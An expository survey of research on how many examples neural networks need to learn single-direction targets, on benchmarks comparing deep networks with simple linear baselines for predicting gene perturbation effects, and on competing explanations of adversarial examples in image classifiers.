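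A rough calculation explains the last rate. Let m = v·w be the overlap between the current direction v and the true direction w, both of length 1. In high dimensions two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so m starts near 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. Each training step moves m towards 1 by about s·m^(p−1) on average, where s is the step size. It also moves m up or down at random by about s. For p = 3 and m = 0.1, the movement towards 1 is about 1% of the random movement.

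Over n steps, the random movements add up to about s√n. This must stay below the starting overlap, m = 1/√d, so s can be at most 1/√(nd). The useful movements add up to n·s·m^(p−1), which must reach about 1/√d to increase the overlap noticeably. Substituting the largest allowed s and the starting value of m gives n ≈ d^(p−1).

As m grows, the useful movement gets stronger and progress speeds up. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that when p is 2 or more, all but a vanishing share of the data goes into the initial search rather than the final approach.

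Their analysis keeps the weight vector at a fixed length, which ordinary training does not do. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) removed this restriction in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. They proved that, for bounded targets, ordinary single-pass training also needs at least about d^(p−1) examples. Their result also covers deep networks, provided that a few unusually large steps do not dominate training.

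### Transforming the labels

For z³ − 3z, single-pass training therefore needs about d² examples, fewer than the roughly d³ needed with fixed cubic features but still far more than d. This obstacle comes from how the method uses the labels, since changing the labels in a simple way removes it.

The curve z³ − 3z rises to 2 at z = −1, then falls, and exceeds 2 only when z is above 2. So every example with a label above 2 has w·x above 2. About 2.3% of examples qualify, and the average of their x vectors is about 2.4w. When x has 100 coordinates, averaging 100 such examples gives an estimate whose overlap with w is about 0.92, and collecting them takes roughly 4,400 examples in all. With 10,000 coordinates, the same accuracy takes about 440,000 examples, far fewer than d², which is 100 million.

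This procedure replaces each label y with 1 if y is above 2 and with 0 otherwise. The new labels have an information exponent of 1. Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent of g, p*, as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that p* is 2 for even polynomials, meaning those with g(−z) = g(z), and 1 for all other polynomials.

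Nobody has to transform the labels by hand, because gradient descent can do it by using an example twice. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a single hidden unit whose weights start at zero. Let σ be its activation function, σ′ the slope of that function, and η the learning rate. The first step on an example (x, y) changes the weights to

v = η σ′(0) y x

A second step on the same example adds a term proportional to

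y σ′(v·x) x = y σ′(η σ′(0) |x|² y) x

The label y now also appears inside σ′, so the second step multiplies x by a non-linear function of y. If σ′ contains a squared term, for example, this function of y contains a y³ term. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·x is zero, but the average of y³·x is 324w.

In an experiment with this cubic, Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units. The network did not find the direction in single-pass training, even with on the order of d² examples. It reached a low error on new inputs when it was trained for 16,384 steps on one fixed set of roughly d examples.

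Reuse works only if the learning rate is high enough. The squared length |x|² is about d, so η must be about 1/d for the argument of σ′ to be of order 1. With a much smaller η, σ′ hardly varies and the second step repeats the first. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that as the learning rate falls, the number of examples needed rises from about d^(p*−1) to about d^(p−1), for exponents of at least 2. They also got the benefit without reuse by updating the second layer before the first at each step and giving the second layer a high learning rate. This puts y² into the update, which is enough for z³ − 3z.

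The table compares the growth rates for several functions, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. The last column gives the best proven rate for a method with a practical running time.

| g(z) | p | p* | Fixed polynomial features | Single pass | Best efficient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | d | d | d |
| z² | 2 | 2 | d² | d log d | d |
| z³ | 1 | 1 | d³ | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d³ | d² | d |
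| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d⁴ | d³ | d |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | Depends on the accuracy required | d³ | d² |

### How close networks come to the limit

No method can learn w from far fewer than d examples, so about d examples is called the information-theoretic limit. Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can come within logarithmic factors of this limit for every polynomial g. Unlike usual training, their procedure trains the first layer until its units point along w, and only then trains the second. The proof also uses polynomial activation functions, which can differ from unit to unit.

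Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, asked whether reusing examples can remove the last logarithm for z². They studied a single unit with the same activation function as the target, trained on all the data at every step. With z² itself, reuse did not remove the logarithm under one common training objective, which rewards outputs that correlate with the labels. Training under this objective amounts to finding the dominant direction of a matrix that adds up the examples, each weighted by its label, and a few examples with very large labels can dominate that matrix and hide w. When they capped z² at large values, about d examples were enough, while single-pass training still needed d log d.

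Real tasks usually depend on more than one direction. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of several hidden directions. It shows that a two-layer network can learn such a target from close to d examples in close to d² time. In the proof, the first layer has to train until noise no longer obscures the directions, but stop before all the units turn towards the strongest direction and the network loses the others.

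Their proof requires Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of directions and layer-by-layer training. It also excludes targets with directions that the network can detect only after learning others. Bruna and Hsu name one exception to the usual practice of training layers separately, a 2023 result by Margalit Glasgow. Glasgow showed that ordinary training of both layers of a ReLU network can learn the XOR of two inputs hidden among d inputs, each −1 or 1, from about d examples. A linear model on fixed features would need a separate feature for every pair of inputs, or 4,950 features for 100 inputs.

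### Targets that stay hard

For z² exp(−z²), no transformation of the labels helps, because its generative exponent is 4. Damian and colleagues proved that when the generative exponent p* is above 2, efficient algorithms that use the data only through averages with limited precision need at least about d^(p*/2) examples. Chen and colleagues showed that two-layer networks can reach this rate with a specially designed training method. In their simulations with z² exp(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as the theory predicts. About d examples contain enough information to find the direction by brute-force search, so the difficulty is computational.

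Such functions may matter little in practice. In *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) describe most of them as fine-tuned, meaning that a small change to the function often makes it easy again. The main exceptions resemble parity. They find it more useful to distinguish functions by whether they are even. If g is not even, an efficient method can typically learn something about w from any fixed multiple of d examples, but if g is even, that multiple must exceed a threshold.

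Heavy noise can make even these targets hard to learn. Defilippis and colleagues studied even functions as λ, the ratio of signal to noise, becomes small. With unlimited computation, the number of examples needed grows as d/λ. The best efficient methods of a standard type match this rate for z², but for z⁴ − 6z² + 3 they need a number that grows as d/λ². If λ falls 100-fold, these methods need 100 times as many examples for z² and 10,000 times as many for z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

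Rapidly oscillating functions are hard for a different reason. Barzilai and Shamir studied g(z) = sin(√d·z), which oscillates faster as the number of inputs, d, grows. Its information exponent is 1, but for d = 100 its average slope is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, so the training signal is negligible. Other algorithms can learn this function efficiently, but they proved that ordinary single-pass training of a two-layer network cannot learn it in any number of steps polynomial in d. This holds even if the hidden units use sine activations, so that a single unit could represent the target exactly.

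### VC dimension

An older measure of data needs, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, depends only on the model. It is the largest number of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way using two labels. A straight line can separate three points in all eight ways if they do not lie on one line, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. For example, a line cannot produce the XOR labelling of the corners of a square. Straight-line classifiers in the plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3, and linear classifiers with d inputs have a VC dimension of d + 1. For ReLU networks with W parameters in L layers, it can be as high as roughly WL log W.

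For a type of classifier with VC dimension V, about V/ε² examples are enough to guarantee an error rate within ε of the best classifier of that type, whatever the data distribution. For a linear classifier with 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 examples. A ReLU network with the same inputs and one layer of 1,024 hidden units has over 100,000 parameters. Even if its VC dimension only equals its parameter count, the formula gives over 10 million examples, about 1,000 times as many as for the linear classifier.

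But the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible data and target, so it is a poor guide to any particular case. A ReLU network has the same VC dimension whether its target is z³ or z³ − 3z, yet single-pass training needs about d examples for z³ and about d² for z³ − 3z. Reusing examples reduces the number needed for z³ − 3z to about d without changing the network. VC dimension also doesn't account for which solutions the training method tends to find. Many large networks can fit arbitrary labels on their whole training set, so their VC dimension is at least the size of that set. The formula then gives no useful guarantee, even for a network that predicts new examples well.

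### Fit between model and target

The number of examples a linear model needs also varies. If y = w·x without noise, it needs 100 examples for 100 inputs, but it can need fewer if w has a known structure. When only k of the d weights are non-zero, Bruna and Hsu describe a method whose data needs grow as k log(2d/k), an expression that equals about 18 for 5 non-zero weights out of 100. But if y = (w·x)³ − 3(w·x), the best linear prediction is zero for every input, and more examples will not improve it.

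The target z³ lies in between. Its best linear approximation is 3z, which reduces the squared error from 15 to 6. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, least squares on the raw inputs gives an error a little below 7. These examples are too few to determine the 176,851 coefficients of a full cubic model. A linear model can therefore be a reasonable choice for a non-linear target when examples are scarce, as they often are in biology.

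## Predicting the effects of gene changes: simple linear models against deep networks

The genes in a cell affect one another, so making one gene more or less active can change the activity of hundreds of others. Biologists study this by altering a gene in living cells (a perturbation) and then counting the RNA molecules that each gene produces (its expression). Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million pairs of genes, far more than anyone could test. Researchers therefore train models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

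Many of the newer models are foundation models, large networks that learn general patterns from broad data (pretraining) and then train further on a specific task (fine-tuning). Two of them, scGPT and scFoundation, learned from measurements of millions of single cells, and their developers reported that they could predict the effects of perturbations. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested these two and five other deep networks against very simple linear models and found that no network consistently beat the simple models.

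### Adding up two effects

The first test used data from Norman and colleagues, who had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on all 100 single-gene changes and 62 of the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. They did this five times, each with a new random split of the pairs. Besides scGPT and scFoundation, they tested GEARS, which links genes through their recorded functions, CPA, and three foundation models designed for other tasks (scBERT, Geneformer and UCE).

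The main baseline simply adds the two single effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y_A and y_B are the average expression values after perturbing gene A or gene B alone, and y₀ is the average in unperturbed cells. The formula subtracts y₀ once because y_A and y_B both include it. If a gene's average expression is 5.0 in unperturbed cells, 5.4 after perturbing A and 5.7 after perturbing B, the prediction for the pair is 6.1. The formula has no trained parameters and uses no data on pairs.

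Every affine function of two switches follows this rule, but exclusive-or does not. Each pair of genes is therefore a small test of whether an affine function is enough to describe how cells respond.

The error was the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and measured values for the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. The overall result was the same with a correlation-based score and with other selections of genes, including those that changed most.

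A benchmark like this can be unfair if researchers run other people's models badly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code. The CPA team sent a correction, but it made CPA perform worse, so the published results use the original version. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also gave UCE and scBERT the measured values of the perturbed genes, even for the test pairs, which could only help those two models.

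### Why the additive rule is hard to beat

The 124 pairs and 1,000 genes give 124,000 readings. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues counted a reading as an interaction if it differed from the additive prediction by more than noise would explain. They found 5,035 interactions, about 4% of the readings. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects in 2.3% of all readings, which they call buffering, and larger in 0.6%, which they call synergy. Most of the other interactions involved genes that the two perturbations pushed in opposite directions. Two effects with the same sign never combined into one with the opposite sign.

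The additive rule was right to within the noise for about 96% of readings. To beat it, a network has to predict some of the remaining 4% correctly without adding errors elsewhere. Smaller interactions may exist, but these measurements could not separate them from noise.

The expression values are logarithms, so adding them multiplies the original quantities. Suppose unperturbed cells contain 100 copies of some RNA, perturbing A doubles that number and perturbing B triples it. For cells with both perturbations, adding the effects on the log scale predicts 100 × 2 × 3 = 600 copies, whereas adding them on the original scale predicts 100 + 100 + 200 = 400. The baseline is therefore linear only after a non-linear step that researchers chose in advance, much as a linear model can solve exclusive-or when given the product of the inputs as a feature.

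The scale also determines what counts as an interaction. A measured value of 400 copies would count as buffering on the log scale, but as no interaction on the original scale, because there the two effects add up.

The additive rule predicts no interactions by definition, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested separately whether the networks could find them. For each network, they took the predictions that differed most from the additive rule's and checked how many corresponded to real interactions. None of the networks did better than a baseline that always predicts no change (ŷ = y₀).

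That baseline has some success because it differs most from the additive rule when the two single effects add up to a large change, which is also when there is the most room for buffering. It can never find synergy. The networks also predicted mostly buffering, and their rare predictions of synergy were seldom right. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not change with the perturbation, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied considerably less than the measurements.

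### Genes that nobody has perturbed

The additive rule requires measurements of both single effects. According to their developers, GEARS and the foundation models can predict the effect of perturbing a gene even if it was never perturbed in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which experimenters had suppressed single genes. Two used K562 cells and one used RPE1 cells, which come from the human retina. They left out CPA because it was not designed for this task, and scFoundation because most of the genes it requires were missing from the data.

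One baseline predicts the average response b over all training perturbations, whichever gene is perturbed. The other is a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y is a table with one row per measured gene and one column per perturbation. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of P describes a perturbed gene with ten numbers. W is a 10 × 10 matrix of weights. The prediction for measured gene i under perturbation j is

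bᵢ + Σₖ Σₗ Gᵢₖ Wₖₗ Pⱼₗ

Both sets of features are fixed in advance, so the model is linear in its parameters, the 100 weights in W.

The features in G come from principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the training data. The model reuses rows of G for P, so it can handle a gene that nobody has perturbed. The gene's ten numbers are already known because its expression was measured in the other experiments. The model relies on genes with similar responses also having similar effects when suppressed.

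None of the networks consistently beat this model or even the average response.

### Which kind of pretraining helped

A network could still have learned useful features in pretraining, even if its final predictions were poor. To check, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the gene features from scGPT and scFoundation as G and the perturbation features from GEARS as P. With these features, the linear model did at least as well as scGPT and GEARS with their own output layers, so the non-linear output layers gave no measurable advantage here.

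The linear model also beat the average response when it used gene features from scGPT or scFoundation. But it did not consistently beat the linear model that used features from the training data alone.

The version that took its perturbation features from experiments on the other cell line consistently beat all the others. It used K562 data to predict responses in RPE1 cells, and RPE1 data to predict responses in K562 cells. Its predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both lines. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cells gave only a small benefit over random features, probably because such collections show which genes tend to be active together, but not what happens when one of them is suppressed.

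The evidence is limited to four datasets and two cell lines. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that perturbed cells were labelled as unperturbed in a widely used version of one dataset. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the same file for one of their three tests on unseen genes.

### Shared responses

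Predicting the average response works so well partly because many perturbations have similar effects. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, studied this in ten datasets. In the RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, an early phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of unperturbed cells. They attribute the difference to chromosome damage, which many of the perturbations cause and which stops RPE1 cells from dividing. A model can predict this shared response without learning anything about the particular gene.

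Suppose a perturbation shifts gene expression by three units in a direction that all perturbations share and by one unit in a perpendicular direction specific to it. A model that predicts only the shared shift has a cosine similarity of 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 with the true change, where 1 is a perfect match. Measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the average unperturbed cell removes the shared shift and leaves only the one-unit specific shift, which the model does not predict.

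GEARS and scGPT scored higher on datasets where the shared response was stronger, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91 respectively across the ten datasets. When Viñas Torné and colleagues measured changes from the average perturbed cell, all methods scored low on unseen single genes, with scGPT marginally ahead. For pairs of genes whose individual effects were both known, averaging the two effects did about as well as GEARS or scGPT.

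But in a screen of K562 cells, scGPT's predictions partly separated perturbations that damage chromosomes from those that do not. They scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no other method did substantially better than chance.

### Scores that hide the affected genes

A second reason for the success of simple averages is that most genes hardly respond to a given perturbation. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) reports that GEARS's predictions for 509 unseen perturbations had a correlation of 0.977 with measured expression levels, but only 0.076 with measured changes. Predicting the average change for every perturbation gave a correlation of 0.267 with measured changes. The paper names the wrong cell line for its second dataset, so its numbers should be treated with some caution, but in larger comparisons, too, almost any model's predictions correlate highly with raw expression.

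Measuring total error has a similar problem. Suppose that 10 genes out of 1,000 respond to a perturbation, each by one unit more than average. Predicting the average response gives a total error of √10 ≈ 3.2. A model that predicts the 10 changes but is off by 0.15 on every gene has a total error of √1,000 × 0.15 ≈ 4.7. The model's total error is larger, even though its error on the 10 responding genes is far smaller.

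Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, argue that such scores reward models for collapsing to the average. Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) tested the scores in a follow-up, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. A well-calibrated score should clearly separate an uninformative prediction, such as the average, from a very good one. Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that researchers can use real cells with the same perturbation for the good prediction.

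Across 14 datasets and 13 scores, Miller and colleagues found that squared error and the usual correlation of changes were often poorly calibrated. Scores that gave more weight to responding genes, or that compared rankings, were consistently better. On the well-calibrated scores, deep networks beat the average response, the no-change baseline and linear models, and sometimes even the additive rule.

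This weakens the claim that deep networks have learned nothing useful, but weighted scores also have a flaw. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, point out that a score restricted to the most affected genes contains no negative examples, so in the example above, a model could wrongly predict changes in 200 other genes without losing points. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze also suggest predicting outcomes of direct interest, such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract.

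### Benchmarks from 2026

*AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a score that is easier to interpret. For each perturbation, it took the 100 genes with the strongest measured responses and counted how often a model predicted the right direction, up or down. It tested four methods of predicting unseen perturbations against a baseline that always predicts the average training response. Two of the methods were ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and kernel ridge regression, which is non-linear in its inputs but linear in its parameters. The other two were a small neural network and a method that copies the response of the most similar training gene.

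The table shows the score of the average response and the gains of three models, in percentage points. The copying method did worse than the average response on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Average response | Ridge | Kernel ridge | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPE1 | 79.4% | +1.60 | +2.31 | 0.00 |
| K562 | 64.4% | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Norman | 77.0% | +0.94 | +1.44 | +0.32 |

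Only the two regression gains on RPE1 were clearly different from zero. The Norman test had 105 perturbed genes, too few to tell whether the gains there were real.

On RPE1, the gains depended on the amount of training data. With 87 perturbed genes for training, ridge gained 0.19 points and kernel ridge 0.01, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. With 871, ridge gained 1.56 points and kernel ridge 2.38, averaged over five divisions of the data. This is consistent with a non-linear model needing more data to show an advantage, but the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap at every training-set size.

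The result provides little evidence about how well deep networks predict, because Huang and colleagues tested only one and restricted how much its output could change with its input. Its predictions varied from gene to gene only about 1% as much as the real responses did. The regression models also relied on deep learning, since a large pretrained network had computed their inputs from protein sequences.

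Broader comparisons have not found one method that is clearly best. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 scores. The predictions of fine-tuned foundation models varied too little and underestimated synergy. scGPT's predictions moved towards the average of all cells as fine-tuning continued. PerturbNet, a different deep network, was best at identifying which genes were affected by changes to unseen single genes and to combinations of genes. No method worked consistently for predicting responses in a new type of cell.

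*PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* also compared PerturbNet with the linear baseline of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues on the Norman data. It reported that PerturbNet had the highest average accuracy, although on the 50 most affected genes PerturbNet was only about level with the linear model in one or two of five data splits.

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that complex models did not consistently beat simple linear ones on broad trends, but that a linear model failed to predict how cells respond to drugs whose core chemical structure does not appear in the training data. For genes that clearly responded, a linear additive model got the overall size of the response about right but the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. CPA and a small network called Latent Additive got about 81% of directions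 right, but they predicted responses less than a third of the true size.

A simple correction to a linear baseline can also remove a deep network's advantage over it. In *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how different immune cells respond to interferon, a signalling protein. For a new type of cell, their baseline uses the average response of the other types as its prediction. This accounted for 81% of the variation among the 100 most affected genes, less than a deep network called scGen did. Multiplying the average response by one number for each cell type, estimated from the activity of interferon-related genes before treatment, raised the figure to 87% and matched scGen.

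### The Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, held an open competition to predict the effects of perturbations, and more than 1,200 teams submitted results. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models made clear progress in telling perturbations apart and identifying affected genes, but did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all scores. The winning entries combined deep learning with classical statistical features.

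Simple models did well. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that the company's regression model, which it describes as a simple linear model, came 15th overall among 337 teams. Turbine trained it on one average per perturbation instead of on individual cells. In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, LaPierre, another competitor, reports that a kernel ridge regression came 38th out of more than 1,200 entries and first on one measure of correlation. By LaPierre's account, the winning entry added features from per-perturbation averages to scFoundation, a foundation model.

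The 2026 competition is harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams must predict the effects of suppressing genes in six cell lines without having trained their models on perturbations of those lines. The organizers supply no training set, so teams can't use the additive rule or an average over earlier perturbations of the same cells, and must bring in data from elsewhere.

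### Strong baselines in other fields

Similar results exist outside biology. In 2022 one-layer linear models forecast time series more accurately than several transformers on nine datasets, as Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. Later that year a transformer called PatchTST, which reads a series in short segments instead of single time points, had lower errors than those linear models on most of the same datasets.

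To see how common such cases are, Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep learning method. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write a baseline for each task. It could not use pretrained networks, and each baseline had to run within 30 minutes on ordinary processors. They measured its strength as

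(baseline score − trivial score) / (deep learning score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a fixed guess, such as the most common answer. If that guess is right 50% of the time, the deep network 90% and the baseline 88%, the strength is (88 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 95%.

The median over the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published network. Counting failed runs as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged. The language model often had access to the published score while it worked, and its training data may have included the papers or their data. Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with the published scores instead of rerunning the deep networks.

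Most of these baselines were not linear. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A decision tree with two levels of yes-or-no questions can compute exclusive-or, a non-linear function. Another 47 used PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The study therefore compares simple and complex models rather than linear and non-linear ones.

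On six of the 36 tasks, the baselines recovered less than half of the deep network's gain. The inputs for all six were raw sequences, molecular structures written as text, or the positions of atoms, rather than a table of ready-made features. But baselines came close to the published networks on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, so the type of input does not fully explain the poor results.

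## Altered images and unfamiliar inputs: which operations make networks unpredictable

A model with a low average error can still fail badly on particular inputs. An image classifier may change its answer when someone alters every pixel by an amount too small to see. A network that works well on inputs like its training data may also make large errors on inputs outside that range. According to an influential explanation, the failure on altered images comes from linearity, though people tend to blame both failures on non-linearity.

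### The linear explanation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such images in 2013, and early explanations attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

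The argument starts with a linear model, whose output is w·x. Adding a change η to the input shifts the output by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the change that shifts the output most raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, or does the reverse to lower the output. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn.

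Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each weight has size 0.05 and each pixel changes by 0.01. Each pixel then contributes 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the change in output. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up and the output shifts by 5. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05. The matched change has 100 times the effect of random noise of the same size, so a classifier can tolerate noise and still fail on an adversarial example.

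Deep networks often use parts such as ReLU that are linear over wide ranges, because these are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the same kind of change should therefore work on deep networks. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how the error depends on each pixel, then raises or lowers each pixel's value by ε, whichever increases the error. They tried it on MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink. People can still read the altered digits.

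| Model | Error rate on altered digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Softmax regression computes one weighted sum per digit and converts the sums into probabilities. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so it is piecewise linear, like ReLU. An RBF unit responds strongly only near one point, and its response fades in every direction from that point. The RBF network was wrong more than half the time, but with very low confidence.

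The altered digits also fooled models other than the one they were made for. When the maxout network and softmax regression both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when the maxout and RBF networks both got one wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that a maxout network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data.

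Non-linearity can also help networks resist altered images. A deep network can keep its output constant around each training example and still give different answers for different classes, which a linear model cannot do because its slope is the same everywhere. When Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on altered digits as well as normal ones, a maxout network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise left the error rate at 86% or more. They also tried deep networks with RBF and similar units, but those that resisted the attack had high errors even on their training data.

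### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the output also grows with the number of pixels, n. A shift of 5 changes the answer only if the output was within 5 of the class boundary. If weights and pixel values keep their usual sizes, the output w·x and the shift w·η both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays the same.

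To check this, they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them fail on 99% of the test digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also built a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An image reaches the classifier's boundary only when its right half is turned grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

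Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by the angle of the classifier's boundary. Suppose x₁ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while x₂ always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. The signs of x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ both classify every example correctly. But the point (1, 0) is 1 unit from the first classifier's boundary and only about 0.1 units from the second's. Ordinary test data would not reveal this difference, because x₂ hardly varies. Both classifiers are linear, so linearity allows adversarial examples but does not by itself produce them. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a suitable penalty on large weights prevented the strongest adversarial examples.

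In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether deep networks are linear over such small distances. Their algorithm finds every point where a ReLU network's slope changes along the line between two inputs. It found many such points between an image and its adversarial copy, and they tended to be denser than in random directions. Along this line, the slopes differed from those at the original image by more than 250% on average. This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which both images lie on the same linear piece, but not a weaker version, because a single step based on the slopes at the original image often changes the network's answer.

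### Real but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a new class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, an altered image might look like a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

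The new network got 63.3% of them right when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when each class had a fixed replacement. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. With fixed replacements, everything a person could recognize in the training images pointed to the wrong class. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and help classify them. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because small changes can reverse them.

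They do not rule out other causes, and mention adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran built without using such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. If they were as useful as visible ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

A linear example shows how a pattern can be both useful and fragile. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels averages 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel identifies the class only 50.8% of the time. The sum of all the pixels averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign identifies the class correctly 97.7% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.04 towards the other class swaps the two averages, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. No classifier could do better on the unaltered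 images, so the weakness comes from the data. Extra pixels do not reduce the change needed per pixel, as Tanay and Griffin argued, but they make it possible to classify accurately from clues this weak.

### Training for local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that making a network more linear can make it less vulnerable to altered images, so linearity is not the only cause of the vulnerability.

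Adversarial training searches for a damaging change to each image, usually by following the slope of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) in several small steps. When each search took only one or two steps, the loss around each image became jagged, and its slope at the image was a poor guide to the damaging changes that still existed. These networks classified about 84% of normal CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but 0% under a strong attack. With four steps, the loss was much closer to linear, and accuracy under attack was 45.9%.

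Qin and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departures from linearity. Let ℓ(x) be the loss, δ a change to the input and ∇ℓ(x) the slopes of the loss at x. Let γ be the largest gap, over all permitted changes, between the true loss and a straight-line prediction from those slopes. Then

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ

A change cannot raise the loss much if both terms on the right are small. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Qin and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 4/255 of its range. The network trained with their penalty classified 47.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36. When pixels could change four times as much, the advantage disappeared, and no method exceeded 8% accuracy.

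The penalty applies to the loss, not to the network's output, so the result is consistent with the sum for 10,000 pixels. For a linear model with the loss ½(y − w·x)², γ is half the square of the largest possible shift in the output, so a shift of 5 gives γ = 12.5. The penalty therefore discourages steep slopes, even in a linear model, as well as bends.

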